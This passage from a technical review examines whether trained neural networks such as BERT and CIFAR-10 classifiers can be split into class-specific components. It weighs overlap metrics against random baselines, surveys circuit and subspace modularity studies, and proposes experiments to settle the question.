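| DBPedia-14 | SAVED, starting from weight sizes | 12.72% | 0.9223 | Failed |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, individual weights | 0.97% | 0.9940 | Failed |
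| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole units | 37.95% | 0.9885 | Failed |
| DBPedia-14 | Mutual information, whole units | 34.91% | 0.8668 | Failed |
| AG News | SAVED | 21.25% | 0.3950 | Failed |

Decomposition also failed for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small. SAVED's components were distinct but disagreed with the original networks too often. Masking individual weights could restore agreement, but the components were then nearly identical. Lee and colleagues give no figures for either network.

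The components in Wanda's first row agree with the reference almost perfectly but are practically the same network, which shows why the contract needs a limit on overlap. Their similarity is weak evidence about BERT, though, because if every component uses the same sample texts, the class hardly affects Wanda's scores or which weights it keeps.

Even in the single success, disagreement varies widely between classes, from 1.65% for the best component to 50.72% for the worst, with a median of 6.75%. The worst component's rate is about what a coin toss would give on a yes-or-no question. The other 13 components can make up for a bad one in the combined answer, but the bad component would be useless to a developer who wanted to reuse it alone.

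### How distinct are random components?

An overlap of 0.36 sounds low, but components chosen at random would score about the same. If two components each keep a random share p of the units, they share p² of the network and together cover 2p − p², so their overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For components that keep half the units, this is one third. Random components stay under the 0.5 limit on average if they keep fewer than two thirds of the units.

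The published figure is the largest overlap among the 91 pairs of DBPedia components, so it should be a little above the average. The largest of 91 random overlaps would be about 0.37 with 1,000 units and about 0.34 with 10,000. SAVED also couldn't have done much better than chance. If 14 components each keep half of the units, the average unit belongs to seven of them, and the largest overlap is at least 0.30.

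This doesn't mean that SAVED chose units at random. Wanda also removed half of the units and had a disagreement rate of 38%, so the choice clearly matters for fidelity. But the overlap figure doesn't show that different classes need different units, because a redundant network could produce it too. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and no output biases contains two identical copies of every hidden unit, and each component keeps one copy from each pair, chosen at random. Each component halves every logit, so the chosen class never changes. The components have an average overlap of one third even though they all compute the same function, and if there are many pairs, they pass the whole contract.

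The table suggests that something like this may be happening. SAVED normally starts with every unit equally likely to survive. When it instead started by favouring units with large weights, the largest overlap rose from 0.3629 to 0.9223 for the same network and classes. Lee and colleagues explain that the second start ties every component to the same large units. That is plausible, but it also means the overlap partly reflects how the search began.

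Networks can also use separate weights for the same function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs. They froze the weights and learned which ones each sum needed. Removing the weights for the first sum from a feed-forward network cut its accuracy on that sum to 20%, but accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. A limit on overlap would favour this network, which had learned addition twice, over one that had learned it once and reused it, although engineers usually want modules to be reused.

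Overlap can be low even when one set of weights contains the other. In another network, Csordás and colleagues found that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If all the addition weights had also served multiplication, the overlap would have been only 1/3.8, or 0.26. They therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which would give 1 in this case. Where they can, they draw conclusions from what the network can no longer do after the weights are removed, rather than from overlap alone.

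### Half-size components and verification

Fourteen half-size components together contain seven times as many units as the original network. That may not matter to someone who needs only one component, but running all of them takes more computation than running the original.

Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that decomposition makes verification much more scalable, but they report no verification experiment and leave the link between the two to future work. The idea has some appeal, because 40 unstable ReLU units allow about a trillion combinations of on and off states, while 14 components with 20 such units each allow fewer than 15 million in total.

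The saving applies only to properties of a single component. To prove that the decomposed network ranks class A above class B, a verifier must compare the logits of two components, which together again have 40 unstable units. It must then repeat the comparison for each remaining class. The equivalence verifiers described earlier also cannot handle BERT, because it is a transformer.

### Is there a divide between language and vision?

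Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be decomposed and that vision models are hard to decompose. They suggest that BERT stores the information about each class in a few separate places, while vision models spread it over shared features. But the decomposition passed on only one of the two language tasks, which is weak support for such a general claim. On the other, AG News, it failed by a wide margin, with 18% to 31% disagreement in every class.

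They suggest that this failure may have occurred because AG News has only four classes, so each half-size component must cover a broader range of texts. They acknowledge that the two datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The comparison between language and vision has the same problem, because it includes only one image dataset and the architectures differ. The vision failures occurred under several settings of SAVED, which makes an unlucky search a less likely explanation, but another method might still succeed.

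By contrast, an older experiment suggests that image classifiers do have some class-specific weights. Csordás and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and learned a mask that kept the weights needed for nine of the ten classes. Removing the other weights sharply lowered accuracy on the tenth class and barely affected the rest. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, for example, the network tended to call aeroplanes birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Part of the drop may come from the mask's training, since never answering "aeroplane" improves accuracy when the training data has no aeroplanes.

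This is compatible with the high overlap that Lee and colleagues found when they masked individual weights. Two components with 1,000 weights each might share 950, an overlap of 0.90, while each class still depends on the 50 weights found only in its own component.

Vision transformers may also have class-specific structure in their connections. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that let a vision transformer recognise one class. They replaced the signals on all other connections with those from a copy of the image in which the object had been painted out. They report that suppressing the resulting circuits can correct confusions between similar classes, which suggests that the circuits are related to those classes.

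Developers can also train for separation, as Ngo and colleagues did with their class-wise modules. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) learn a different mask for each class, then train the masked networks together with one shared set of weights. Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest that specialised components are possible for image classes, but don't show that an ordinary network already contains them.

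### Large parts are shared, single neurons are unstable

For language-model circuits, the answer depends heavily on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of parts that seemed to matter most. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and another from single neurons.

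They then set each circuit's activity to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. The last two columns show how much more accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit than when they zeroed another task's.

| Selection method | Recurring share, large parts | Recurring share, neurons | Extra damage, large parts | Extra damage, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
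| RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The recurring share is the fraction of a typical prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Large components recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because every task uses them. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a layer's activity as a few active features out of many, and in one model these features behaved much like neurons.

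There were exceptions in both directions. The large parts that belonged only to the addition circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. But removing the neuron circuit for completing sentences with the right name didn't affect performance on that task at all.

Li and Subramani also made a comparison that the SAVED experiments lack. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, and neither number alone is enough to tell whether two tasks use different mechanisms.

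*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also shows that two circuits can support similar abilities with largely different parts. It compares formal tasks, which test the rules of a language, with functional tasks, which put language to use. Circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but circuits for different formal tasks didn't overlap especially strongly either. Circuits for formal tasks still did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

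### Separate subspaces in shared neurons

Two functions can use the same neurons and still be separate, as p and q are in the earlier example where units hold p + q and p − q. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, therefore test for separation at three levels. The strictest assigns whole units to each function, the next allows a rotation, and the loosest allows any reversible linear map that doesn't stretch different directions too unevenly.

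Their test comes from neuroscience. Two functions show a double dissociation if removing one subspace harms only the first function and removing another harms only the second. If d₁ and d₂ are the intended losses of accuracy and c₁ and c₂ are the side effects on the other function, the index is

max(0, min(d₁, d₂) − max(c₁, c₂)).

In one experiment, small recurrent networks received noisy motion and colour inputs, and a signal indicated which to report. Their accuracy was 87.2% on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, so the index, which is the difference between them, is about 0.28.

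The other experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks. The table gives the results for two of them, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli, which need quite different computations. Softplus and tanh are alternatives to the ReLU.

| Networks | Single units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
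| Motion and colour, tanh | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

Someone who looked only at single units would conclude that the tanh networks have no separate parts. A flexible enough map might produce a separation that isn't in the network, but the controls make this unlikely. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above 0.052, even at the best settings.

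The evidence for larger models is weaker because Saha and colleagues only checked whether similar inputs lie close together in each subspace of pretrained vision and language models, and did not remove any subspace. With a linear map on one vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its artistic style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. With whole units instead of a linear map, the ratio was 1.1. ResNets were the main exception, with style ratios close to 1 even with a linear map.

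This shows that the information is separable, not that the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction in the activity predicted the motion signal well, with an R² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace from a vision model to test whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects.

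These results only partly support decomposition for vision models, because content and style are not classes, and nobody has shown that the ten classes of CIFAR-10 occupy separate subspaces. The method also separates only two functions at a time and leaves a remainder that both functions may need. In the motion and colour networks, removing that remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%.

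Subspaces are also of little use to an engineer who wants smaller modules, because computing a direction that mixes all the neurons in a layer still takes all of those neurons. Subspaces are more useful to a researcher who wants to change one function without changing another, as Bushnaq and colleagues hope to do with parameter components.

Directions seem more reproducible than individual parts. In sparse autoencoders trained from 96 seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit and combines its features into directions for steering the model. With new example texts, the circuits' connections had overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, while the directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Some of that stability comes from averaging over many features. *Decomposing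 Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces without naming their functions in advance, but the resulting division is still coarse.

### Experiments that would settle it

The most useful missing experiment would run SAVED twice for the same class with different random seeds. If the two components overlapped by about 0.36, as components for different classes do, the low overlap between classes would reflect redundancy or chance. If they overlapped by 0.9 while components for different classes stayed near 0.36, the case for class-specific structure would be strong.

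Two earlier studies show that high same-class overlap is possible. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found an average overlap of 0.93 across 100 comparisons. Anani and colleagues repeated their certified search with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes and found an average of 0.97. However, this second method is stable by design, and both figures would need to be compared with the overlap between different classes.

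Ablation would test the components more directly. For each class, researchers could remove from the whole network the units used mainly by that class's component, then compare the damage to that class with the damage to the other 13. Removing random sets of units of the same size would give a baseline. This would extend the double-dissociation test to many classes, counting two components as different only if the network relied on them for different classes.

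Testing the supposed divide between language and vision requires networks that differ in as little else as possible. Researchers could first train BERT on four of the 14 DBPedia classes. If SAVED then failed as it did on AG News, the number of classes would explain the failure better than the texts would. They could then compare one transformer architecture on several text and image datasets with equal numbers of classes, and publish the disagreement and overlap for every run, including the failures.
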